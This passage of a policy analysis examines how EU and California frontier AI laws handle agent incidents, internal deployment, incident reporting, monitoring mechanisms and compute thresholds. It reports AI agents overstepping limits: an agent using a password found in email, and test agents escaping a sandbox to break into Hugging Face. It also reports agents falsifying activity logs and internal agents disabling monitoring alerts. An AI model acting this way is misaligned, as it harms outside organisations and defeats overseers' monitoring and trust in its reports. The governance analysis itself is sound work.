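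| Brill (gives it access) | What the agent did in Brill's own systems | Passwords, permissions and who approves actions | None |

Harrow's servers processed every step, including the request to log in, but the text didn't show whether the customer had agreed to the login. Brill knew it had no right to enter the warehouse system, but it wasn't watching the agent. Any of the three could have prevented the harm, but only Harrow has duties under the frontier laws. Harrow could have trained the model to stop when it came across somebody else's password, and Brill could have kept passwords out of the mailbox. Tidewell could probably have taken the simplest precaution, since a few lines of code could have limited the agent to an approved list of systems.

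Those duties may have little effect here. In the EU, the loss might count as serious harm to property, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Harrow would also learn of the loss only if Brill told Tidewell and Tidewell told Harrow, and neither Brill nor Tidewell is required to do so.

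The loss is too small for the state laws to require a report. They would not require one even if the agent had hidden the log-in from Brill, because their rule on deception applies only when a model deceives its own developer, and Brill is a customer of the developer's customer.

The agent's supervisor in the EU depends on who built it. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published by Mondaq, explains that the Commission's AI Office supervises model providers and any systems that they, or companies in the same group, build on their models. National authorities supervise systems built by other companies. The AI Office would oversee both the model and the freight agent if Harrow sold the agent itself or through a subsidiary, but a national authority oversees the agent when Tidewell sells it. This split could make it harder for any one authority to connect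 a fault in the model with the harm it caused.

According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), companies that build systems on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the model's provider has broken its duties. Tidewell could do this, but Brill and its customer could not, because neither builds AI systems. The general complaints tool wouldn't help them either, because it doesn't cover the duties on models. A complaint about Harrow-2 would therefore have to come from Tidewell, which depends on Harrow for its product and may not want to draw attention to its own part in the accident. Harrow's employees and contractors could report a problem anonymously through a separate tool.

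The Commission can also request information itself. On August 29, 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers, some of which concerned safety, outside evaluations and how providers monitor their models once they are on the market. A request like this could require Harrow to explain how it would detect a case like Brill's, but it wouldn't cover Tidewell's records.

### Agents inside the developer

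When a developer runs agents for its own staff, one company supplies the model, builds the agent and gives it access to internal resources. Pistillo's examples of such work include human resources, legal tasks and research. An agent that automates AI research may need access to the company's code, details of its security and safety controls, and large amounts of computing power. Few customers could give an agent that much access.

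Internal models are also often ahead of public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo).

The laws give developers some reason to keep a model internal, because several duties begin when it is released. But an unreleased model earns no sales revenue, so withholding one to avoid a transparency report would rarely be worth it. Delaying the release costs less, especially if the developer is using the model to help build its successor. Internal use alone is not evidence of arbitrage, since OpenAI was using GPT-4 internally before any of the frontier laws existed.

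California's SB 53 explicitly covers the use of models inside the developer. Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* reports that their published frameworks must also explain how they review risks and safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The state treats the summaries as confidential, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the page for submitting them. Officials therefore get some warning about internal agents, but the public may see only the framework.

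These provisions cover catastrophic risk as the company assesses it. They don't require Harrow to list its internal agents, disclose what access those agents have, or report ordinary failures.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act has no comparable clause. It applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, and to companies that place general-purpose models on the market. A model that never leaves its developer seems to fall outside the second category. Pistillo argues that the Act usually covers it anyway:

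1. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union". Harrow does this if it gives its Paris staff an internal coding agent.
2. To be of much use inside a company, a model needs tools and permissions, which make it part of a system.
3. According to Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties on models then apply.

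On this argument, a finished model that sits unused on Harrow's servers is outside the Act, but comes under it once Harrow adds a scaffold that turns it into an agent for its European staff.

Pistillo finds other ways the Act could apply. It covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, which could include Harrow's Paris office. It also covers foreign companies if people use a system's output in the EU. If Harrow ran a research agent in California and sent the results to Paris, the Act could cover the agent. It would probably not cover an agent whose users and output all stayed in California.

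One obstacle is that the same recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exemption only in a footnote, but it could matter in a dispute. Harrow could plausibly rely on it for an agent that tidies up meeting notes. This would be harder if the agent wrote the training code for Harrow's next commercial model. Harrow could also argue that a recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles, and that the relevant article refers to putting systems, not models, into service.

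One of the Act's two research exemptions covers models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, partly because the preamble treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two kinds of research, he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year and counts scaling up production as product development. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, and using an agent to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product development.

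He admits that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and a scientific discovery about AI can end up in a company's next product. A court might therefore find that neither size nor purpose is a reliable test.

The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act, so it may not cover incidents in test environments, according to PYMNTS' summary of his article for The Platform Law Blog. The law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that a model does not count as general-purpose under the Act while its developer uses it only for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market.

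Pistillo and Huijts disagree more about employees' everyday use of a model than about testing. Pistillo also thinks the Act exempts testing before any deployment, but he would apply the Act once employees use the model in their jobs, even if no customer ever gets access. The hardest cases are in between, such as a model that engineers already use every day while another team is still testing it. Pistillo himself calls the Act's application to internal deployment an open question.

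### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the safeguards that normally make them refuse and was running them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, apparently to find answers to the test.

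OpenAI attributed the break-in to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released, in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. A test of one model working alone might not have revealed what the agents could do together.

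Responsibility was much less divided than in the freight example. OpenAI trained the models, set the task, gave the agents their tools and built the environment that failed to contain them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to news reports that the models had gone "rogue", because OpenAI had directed them to carry out cyberattacks and given them the means. Hugging Face was an outside company that had not agreed to take part.

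Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. OpenAI, which had the fullest records of the agents' behaviour, did not disclose its part until July 21.

European Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about incidents before making them public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's own security tests. The officials said they would consider whether more formal steps were necessary.

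It is less clear that the AI Act required OpenAI to tell them. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The difference could depend on which models are involved. One model in the Hugging Face incident was already available to the public, so its provider's duties applied during the test. If every model in a future incident were unreleased, the developer could rely on the testing exemption. By October the AI Office was investigating both companies, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) covers in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act reaches.

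California officials took the view that the state had no right to a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A spokesperson for OpenAI said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but SB 53 did not oblige it to tell Snow's office.

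One part of that conclusion is open to argument. SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR, which investigated the incident with Redwood Research, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but the state would still have had to show that this deception markedly increased catastrophic risk. Snow gave his view before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August.

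The investigators' access was limited. They looked only at June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. A legal duty to report could have given officials a fuller account, or at least the right to ask for one.

The break-in was a failure of containment, and there is no evidence that OpenAI ran the test internally to escape a rule. The frontier laws are meant to encourage developers to test dangerous models before release. That is a good reason to exempt tests from some requirements, so that developers don't avoid looking for dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to exempt harm to a company outside the test. A law could leave the experiment itself unregulated and still require a report whenever it affects somebody else's systems.

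### Other escapes

From May 11 to July 2, 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left messages for other agents on DseWiki, a German website for software developers. Some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). A Commission spokesman confirmed in September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, but would not say when. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover this incident either.

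OpenAI did not formally report another incident, called RubyGems after a public software library. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Over a few months, the Commission learned of one OpenAI incident through direct contact before the announcement, received an incident report about a second, and had no formal report about a third.

California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI's models also accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the allegation is right, OpenAI was responsible for these agents as well, but the access alone would not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. It is also unclear whether reading private data counts as serious harm to property under the AI Act. Any report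 these laws require goes to California or the Commission, not to the foreign government whose data the agents accessed. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organisations. Like the Hugging Face case, this would be a failure to contain agents rather than evidence that OpenAI had chosen a lightly regulated channel.

### The lawsuit and the proposed amendment

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that endangers a community. Both apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model or whether the company has released it, so they can cover internal testing that SB 53 largely leaves out.

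Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In his complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

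In its complaint, the state seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe no more than $200,000. The state has more leverage in its other requests. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But such a lawsuit comes after the harm and depends on the attorney general finding out about it.

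The complaint also cites a problem that OpenAI reported in early October. Agents deployed inside the company, not just those in tests, had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer that relies on its own monitoring to discover incidents could miss the most important ones and so never have to report them.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it opposed the stricter bill that preceded it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation". Developers would look for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in and the alleged access to Australian data. It fits the German wiki less well, because the agents there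 mostly edited public pages. The law would also need to require reporting, or a developer could detect a break-in during a test and not have to tell the state.

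## Monitoring deployed models

OpenAI's proposal would have developers monitor models during training and evaluation. Once a model is on sale, several organisations each hold part of the record of what it does. Tidewell's bookkeeping agent, for example, sends requests to Harrow (both companies are invented), and a cloud company may own the chips that process them. Tidewell runs the software that carries out the agent's actions. A public authority mostly knows only what these companies tell it.

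| | What it records | What the records reveal | Who sees them | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, answers, token counts and accounts | What customers ask for and how much they use | The provider's filters and some of its staff | Who is behind a business account, and what happens to the answers |
| Cloud company | Chips rented, hours, power and network traffic | The size of a job and probably whether it is training | The cloud company | What an inference job is for, and work done elsewhere |
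| Agent platform | Tool calls, permissions and approvals | What an agent did and on whose account | The agent's builder, and sometimes its customer | Whether the owner of another system agreed |
| Public authority | Incident reports and audits | Serious harm, and whether companies kept their promises | Officials, and the public in part | Anything nobody noticed or had to report |

### Requests and accounts

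Harrow has to count tokens to bill its customers. In a September 2026 review of ways to govern AI in use, Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all report token counts for each request. They also count the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. A provider therefore already knows how much inference scaling each customer uses, although none of the frontier laws specifically requires it to report the figure.

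Providers usually also store the text of requests temporarily. In May 2026, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google's standard period was 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. These periods limit how far back an investigation can go. If the dental practice that uses Tidewell's agent finds in October that the agent paid a fraudulent invoice in June, the provider may already have deleted the exchange.

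The provider of a reasoning model can also read the reasoning it writes while working out an answer, which may show that a user is trying to trick the model. But Ansari cites research in which models' written reasoning did not reflect how they reached their answers, so harmless-looking reasoning doesn't prove that a model is behaving well.

A provider sees only the part of a customer's work that passes through its own systems. Someone planning an attack could ask Harrow for half of a program and a competitor for the other half, and both requests might look harmless.

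### Computing workloads

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, because it needs this information for billing and maintenance. Heim and other researchers, whose work Ansari reviews, therefore propose using cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, so that a regulator could rely on a few of them instead of watching every AI developer itself.

Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a compute threshold. At the speed the European Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 2.8 million. The cloud company wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code.

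Unlike chip-hours alone, basic readings from the chips can usually distinguish training from inference, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) found in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine readings a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Training looks different partly because it includes a backward pass, which inference doesn't need. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

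If a cloud company ran 100,000 jobs and 1,000 of them were training, the classifier would find 989 of those, but its 3% false positive rate means it would also flag about 3,000 other jobs. These false positives hardly matter in a search for large training runs, because the company can ignore every customer who used far fewer than 2.8 million chip-hours. It can't narrow a search for harmful inference this way, because a dangerous job may be tiny. The readings also don't show what an inference job is for.

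A cloud company can rely on these readings because its customers don't control the system that reports them. A regulator has less reason to trust them when it is checking the cloud company itself, or a developer that owns its data centre, because the operator's own software delivers the readings and the operator could invent them or replay old ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a way around this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recording the current 10 million times a second. From five seconds of data, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The step in which training updates the weights was especially easy to recognise. But an inspector would need physical access to the chips, probably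 continuously, and the test used only one chip, so it is weak evidence that the method would work in a data centre with 100,000.

Some cloud companies also serve other companies' models, so they can see the requests. For instance, when customers send images to Anthropic's models through Google's platform, Google runs its own check for suspected child sexual abuse material in addition to Anthropic's filters. Ansari considers platforms like this the strongest place to apply controls. Of the twenty mechanisms in the review, ten could serve as main tools for a cloud platform or marketplace, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for a self-regulating industry.

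Cloud records leave out developers that own their chips. They are also incomplete for customers who split their work among several clouds, unless the cloud companies or a regulator combine the records.

### Tool calls and permissions

The software that runs an agent can log each tool the agent used, the inputs it entered, the permission it relied on and the person who approved the step. For Brill Freight, the invented haulage company whose agent deleted 30,000 of a customer's orders, such a log would show that the agent took a password from an email and entered the warehouse system. Harrow's servers processed text about the same steps, but Tidewell's log would link those steps to Brill and to a particular permission, though it wouldn't show whether the warehouse's owner had agreed to them.

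An agent platform can also stop an action before it happens. Tidewell could set a rule that its agent may pay known suppliers up to $5,000 but needs a person's approval for anything larger. The platform can enforce this rule outside the model, so it holds even if a fraudulent email causes the model to attempt a payment.

Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to parts of a model's reasoning, and Google also signs some tool requests. When the customer's software sends the signed text back on the next turn, the provider can tell whether anyone has altered it. But outsiders can't use the signatures to independently verify what happened, so a court would still depend on the provider.

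Records of who authorised whom are less developed. Ansari considered including "delegation chains", which trace an agent's authority back through the people and agents that instructed it, but left them out because no vendor offered them and there was little research on them. If Tidewell's agent asks another company's agent to chase a late payment, the second company may be unable to tell that the request began with an office manager at a dental practice.

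Tidewell may hold the only complete log of its agent's actions. Of the four vendors in the review, only OpenAI offered a ready-made isolated environment for running an agent's tools. The others mainly advised customers on how to build one. Companies like Tidewell therefore often hold the best evidence about an agent, but the frontier laws don't require them to keep it.

### Incident reports and audits

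Officials see less of an AI system than any of the companies that run it, but they can combine reports from companies that would not share their logs with one another. They might find that two small incidents at different firms involve the same weakness in the same model. Reporting and audit duties provide some of this information, though the states require reports of only the most serious incidents.

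Someone then has to decide which reports deserve attention. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's SB 53, describes this triage as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. If the state can't test a model, it has little basis for disputing a company's account of what went wrong.

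Ansari looks for lessons in three older reporting systems. Banks report suspicious transactions under rules that regulators adjust over time, and more than 200 jurisdictions coordinate so that money can't move to a country that doesn't monitor transactions. Drug regulators run their own databases of side effects, so they don't depend entirely on manufacturers to collect evidence. In aviation, independent bodies investigate accidents, and safety reporting is separate from legal blame.

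The aviation model would be a large change for AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites the company's statement that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. This use of the statement gives other developers a reason to look less closely for such incidents or disclose less about them. Protecting these reports from use in court might produce more of them, but the state would lose evidence for one of its few legal tools against harm that falls below SB 53's reporting threshold.

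### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari divides the twenty mechanisms into three groups. Six are for monitoring, which produces evidence about what a system is doing. Seven are for verification, which gives reasons to trust that evidence, and seven are for enforcement, which limits what the system can do. Ansari also rates how close each is to practical use.

| Rating | Meaning | Number | Examples |
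|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token counts, account records, output filters, rate limits |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran |
| Requires R&D | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
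| Speculative | No production version exists | 1 | Energy records for each request |

A regulator could therefore require much of this technology without waiting for new research. But a commercial feature only has to satisfy the provider and its customers, while a regulator also needs it to be complete, consistent and hard to falsify. Customers have a reason to check that Harrow's token counts aren't too high, because they would be overcharged, but nobody has a similar reason to object if Harrow gives a regulator a total that is too low.

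Vendors can also use the same label for different products. All four offer output filtering, but Amazon sells it as an adjustable layer, Anthropic applies it on its own servers, Google lets customers set some of the thresholds, and OpenAI offers a separate free service that the customer's software has to call. A law that required "output filtering" without defining it would give users different protection depending on the vendor. Even the count of fifteen is generous, since it includes reports on capability tests that nobody outside the developer has to confirm.

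How well the mechanisms work also depends on whom they are meant to stop. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a state's resources. None is adequate against a state-level deployer, an organisation with a government's resources that runs the model itself. Seventeen fail outright, and the other three (rate limits, signed tool calls and proof from secure hardware) offer partial protection. This is almost inevitable, because most of the mechanisms depend on whoever runs the service to keep honest logs and leave the filters on.

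The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on Ansari's keyword searches of vendors' documentation. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms for readiness and agreed on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With so few mechanisms, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

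The second rater disagreed on two mechanisms, signed tool calls and readable reasoning, and rated both one step lower. These are among the fifteen, so accepting the lower ratings would reduce the count to thirteen. Nobody checked Ansari's ratings of how the mechanisms perform against different adversaries.

### A hundred dangerous requests in a billion

Even an honest provider with complete logs has trouble finding the few requests that matter. Imagine that Harrow receives a billion requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

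**true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95**

**false alarms = 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000**

Only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If each alarm took two minutes to review, Harrow would need nearly 4,200 people working eight-hour days. To get as few false alarms as true ones, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in ten million while still catching 95% of the dangerous requests.

A second, slower detector could check the flagged requests. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. But the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes. For example, both could flag a lecturer's questions about computer viruses.

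Grouping requests by account changes the task more. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million accounts that send 100 each, and the dangerous ones come from five accounts that send 20 each. Harrow now investigates only accounts with at least five alarms in a day. The five dangerous accounts would average 19 alarms each, so Harrow would almost certainly find them all. If false alarms occurred at random, fewer than one innocent account a day would reach five alarms on average.

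In reality, false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. If 1,000 security firms and laboratories triggered 20,000 of the million false alarms, they would average 20 each, and nearly all would reach the limit.

| What Harrow reviews | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Individual requests | 95 | About 1 million |
| Accounts, if false alarms are random | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
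| Accounts, if 1,000 do work that looks dangerous | 5 | About 1,000 |

One in about 200 is still a low success rate, but 1,000 accounts are few enough to investigate. Harrow could also ask the security firms to identify themselves once, so that it can treat their alarms differently.

An attacker could defeat the account limit by sending one dangerous request from each of 100 accounts. Harrow would then have to link the accounts through payment details or internet addresses, as Anthropic says it did when it accused Chinese companies of distillation. Business accounts have the opposite problem, because each combines many users. If Tidewell grew large enough to send a million requests a day, its account would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and daily random variation of about 30 would hide one user's 19 true alarms. Tidewell could tag each request with a user code, which would let Harrow group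 requests by user without learning anyone's name.

Harrow could also restrict its most dangerous functions to vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. If only 5,000 vetted accounts could get working attack code, and they sent 500,000 requests a day, a 0.1% error rate would produce about 500 false alarms a day, which a small team could review. Harrow would refuse the function to everyone else, so it would no longer have to judge which of them mean harm.

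The detector still has to recognise requests for the restricted function. At the same error rates, Harrow would wrongly refuse about a million harmless requests a day, which would annoy customers but wouldn't require reviewers. Someone who kept rephrasing a dangerous request would have about an even chance of getting past the detector within 14 attempts, if each attempt were independent. By then, the account would probably have set off 13 alarms, so the two methods work better together. If someone stole a vetted user's account, neither method would stop them until the account began to behave unusually.

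These error rates are invented, and a real provider would have trouble measuring its own. It can estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing a sample of alarms, but the dangerous requests it misses raise no alarm to review. To estimate how many it misses, it has to send itself realistic test requests, and the estimate is only reliable if attackers write similar ones.

### Accounting for compute by its use

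A regulator could also look at how a company divides its compute among different uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) explored this as a way to slow the development of more capable AI. In one of its examples, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to check such shares.

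Their basic method has four steps:

1. The company logs all the computation it uses, in chip-hours. A research job's entry names its owner, code and data, and any agents it started. A customer's entry gives the account, the model and the number of tokens, and shows whether the exchange later feeds into training.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and staff then sort the work by use, and the company estimates how much capacity was idle.
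3. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company spends 64% of its compute on research that makes AI more capable. Serving customers takes 19%, plus 2% for exchanges that feed back into training. Filters against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% of capacity is idle.

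This method counts both training and inference and classifies them by purpose. If Harrow-2 writes text for Tidewell, the computation counts as serving a customer, but if it writes the same text to train Harrow's next model, it counts as capability research. Harrow therefore couldn't lower its research share by replacing training with inference, whereas a training-compute threshold may not count some of that inference.

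The result depends on how many H100s the company counts each new chip as. If Harrow used 40,000 new chips for research and 60,000 H100s for customers, and counted each new chip as 2.5 H100s, research would take 62.5% of the total. If it counted each new chip as two H100s, the share would fall to 57% without any change in the work. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

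They also want companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't advance capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute each uses. If 10% of that compute were misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, and if 2% were, a 45% chance. A reader would still have to recognise the mistake from the description, which could be hard because the boundary between safety and capability research is often unclear.

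Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but that figure is an estimate and doesn't come from a trial. They suggest starting with the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or other reports that carry real liability.

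Compute accounting shows how much compute a company uses to serve customers, but not what the customers do with it. Tidewell's invoices and a criminal's search for security flaws would both count as serving customers. A limit on research could increase the share of compute used to serve customers, which is less regulated. In Dean and Larsen's example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of compute, and serving customers rises to 51%.

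Some of the research could also move to an outside company, which could use Harrow's model to generate training data and sell the data to Harrow. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' exchanges with their models.

### Privacy and secrecy

The more closely a provider watches requests, the more it learns about people who have done nothing wrong. In the billion-request example, reviewing every alarm would mean reading roughly a million harmless exchanges a day. Grouping alarms by account reduces the reading but requires the provider to link each person's requests over time. Ansari compares the legal rules for this monitoring to those for communications surveillance, not financial reporting, and notes that it is unsettled how much monitoring privacy law allows.

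Monitoring that leaves out users' text can still reveal it. One of Ansari's two near-term mechanisms would classify requests by recording which specialised parts of a model, called experts, each request activates. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this kind of information. They also cite researchers who recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals, so an inspector's probe could expose trade secrets if it recorded too much or if unauthorised people obtained it. Rahman and Tajdari's slower readings are safer in this respect because they don't give access to a model's weights or training data.

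Some customers have contracts under which the provider keeps none of their text. A law firm or hospital may need such a contract to protect its clients or patients. The provider can still check each request as it arrives and count alarms, but it can't reread the requests later. For this traffic, Dean and Larsen would log the account, the model and the number of tokens, which is enough to measure computation, but without a transcript the provider couldn't investigate an attack.

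The customer could keep the text instead. For some models on Google's platform, customers can store request logs in their own database. If a hospital kept its own logs, a court could order it to hand over the relevant part, and the provider would not need a copy of everything. This works if the customer is a victim or an honest witness, but a customer who planned the harm could delete the evidence.

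Google makes a different exception for some of the most capable models. It keeps logs of requests to certain Claude models for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's retention policy. Customers can keep their privacy by choosing a less capable model, if it is good enough for their work.

Trade secrets also limit what companies will publish. A detailed breakdown of Harrow's computation could show rivals which projects it considers promising, and its customer logs contain other companies' secrets. An auditor could examine the records and publish only totals, but the public would then have to trust the auditor. The AI Futures Project's proposal for published safety research would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design.

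None of these arrangements lets a provider monitor a model that people run on their own hardware, though some models are too large for many users to run this way. At one byte per parameter, a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, more than a single H200 can hold, so many users would have to rent chips and would appear in a cloud company's records. A 20-billion-parameter model fits on a desktop graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, so if someone uses one to commit fraud, the first report will probably come from the victim.

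## Choosing what triggers the rules and who must comply

Monitoring helps a regulator only with companies that have duties in the first place. Four invented companies show how much depends on what triggers those duties:

- Harrow has trained a new model, Harrow-3, with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells access to it through an API. It spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.
- Kestrel, a security company, trained its own model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It runs the model thousands of times on each job to find flaws in software.
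- Tidewell builds agents on Harrow's models and trains nothing.
- Calder Singapore buys access to Harrow-3. Its parent is based in a country to which the United States restricts chip sales.

The state laws impose frontier duties only on Harrow. The EU's duties for systemic-risk models also apply only to Harrow, unless the Commission designates Kestrel's model. Yet Kestrel's service may be as dangerous as anything Harrow sells.

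### Updating the training threshold

The smallest change would be to keep training compute as a first filter and have a regulator update the threshold regularly, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends. The best argument for a compute threshold is still that a regulator can apply it before a dangerous model exists. Caputo (2025) adds that it directs scarce regulatory effort to the large companies best able to bear the burden, but expects this advantage to fade as developers rely less on pre-training.

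To track a fixed level of ability, the threshold would have to halve every nine months if algorithms keep improving at their estimated rate. It would fall from 10²⁶ FLOP to about 4 × 10²⁵ after one year and 6 × 10²⁴ after three. The rule would cover Kestrel's model after about three years and three months, along with many harmless models.

Separate thresholds for particular fields could help. The revoked executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Even that may be too high for some specialised models. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* acknowledges that in some fields dangerous models may need too little compute for any threshold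 to be practical.

Developers can also time their training to avoid a new threshold if they know when it takes effect. Harrow could finish a model a month before a lower threshold took effect and keep selling it for years. The regulator could respond by applying each new threshold to models already on sale, after a notice period, but this would make it harder for developers to plan.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that updating the threshold would be enough, because regulators also have to keep deciding what counts toward it. For example, they must decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. They must also decide whether to cover a new model trained below the threshold if its more efficient design came from a covered model. States could decide differently,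 and developers would have a reason to choose whichever reading kept them below the threshold.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability trigger would cover a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, define the triggering capabilities in consultation with industry and update the definition as the technology changes. The definition would cover abilities linked to the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address. Her best argument is that, under a compute threshold, two models with identical abilities can face different rules.

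She would leave harms such as discrimination to other laws, because adding them to frontier law would turn exceptional rules into general ones. This division would also leave the $6 million loss in the freight example to other laws, since it was far from catastrophic.

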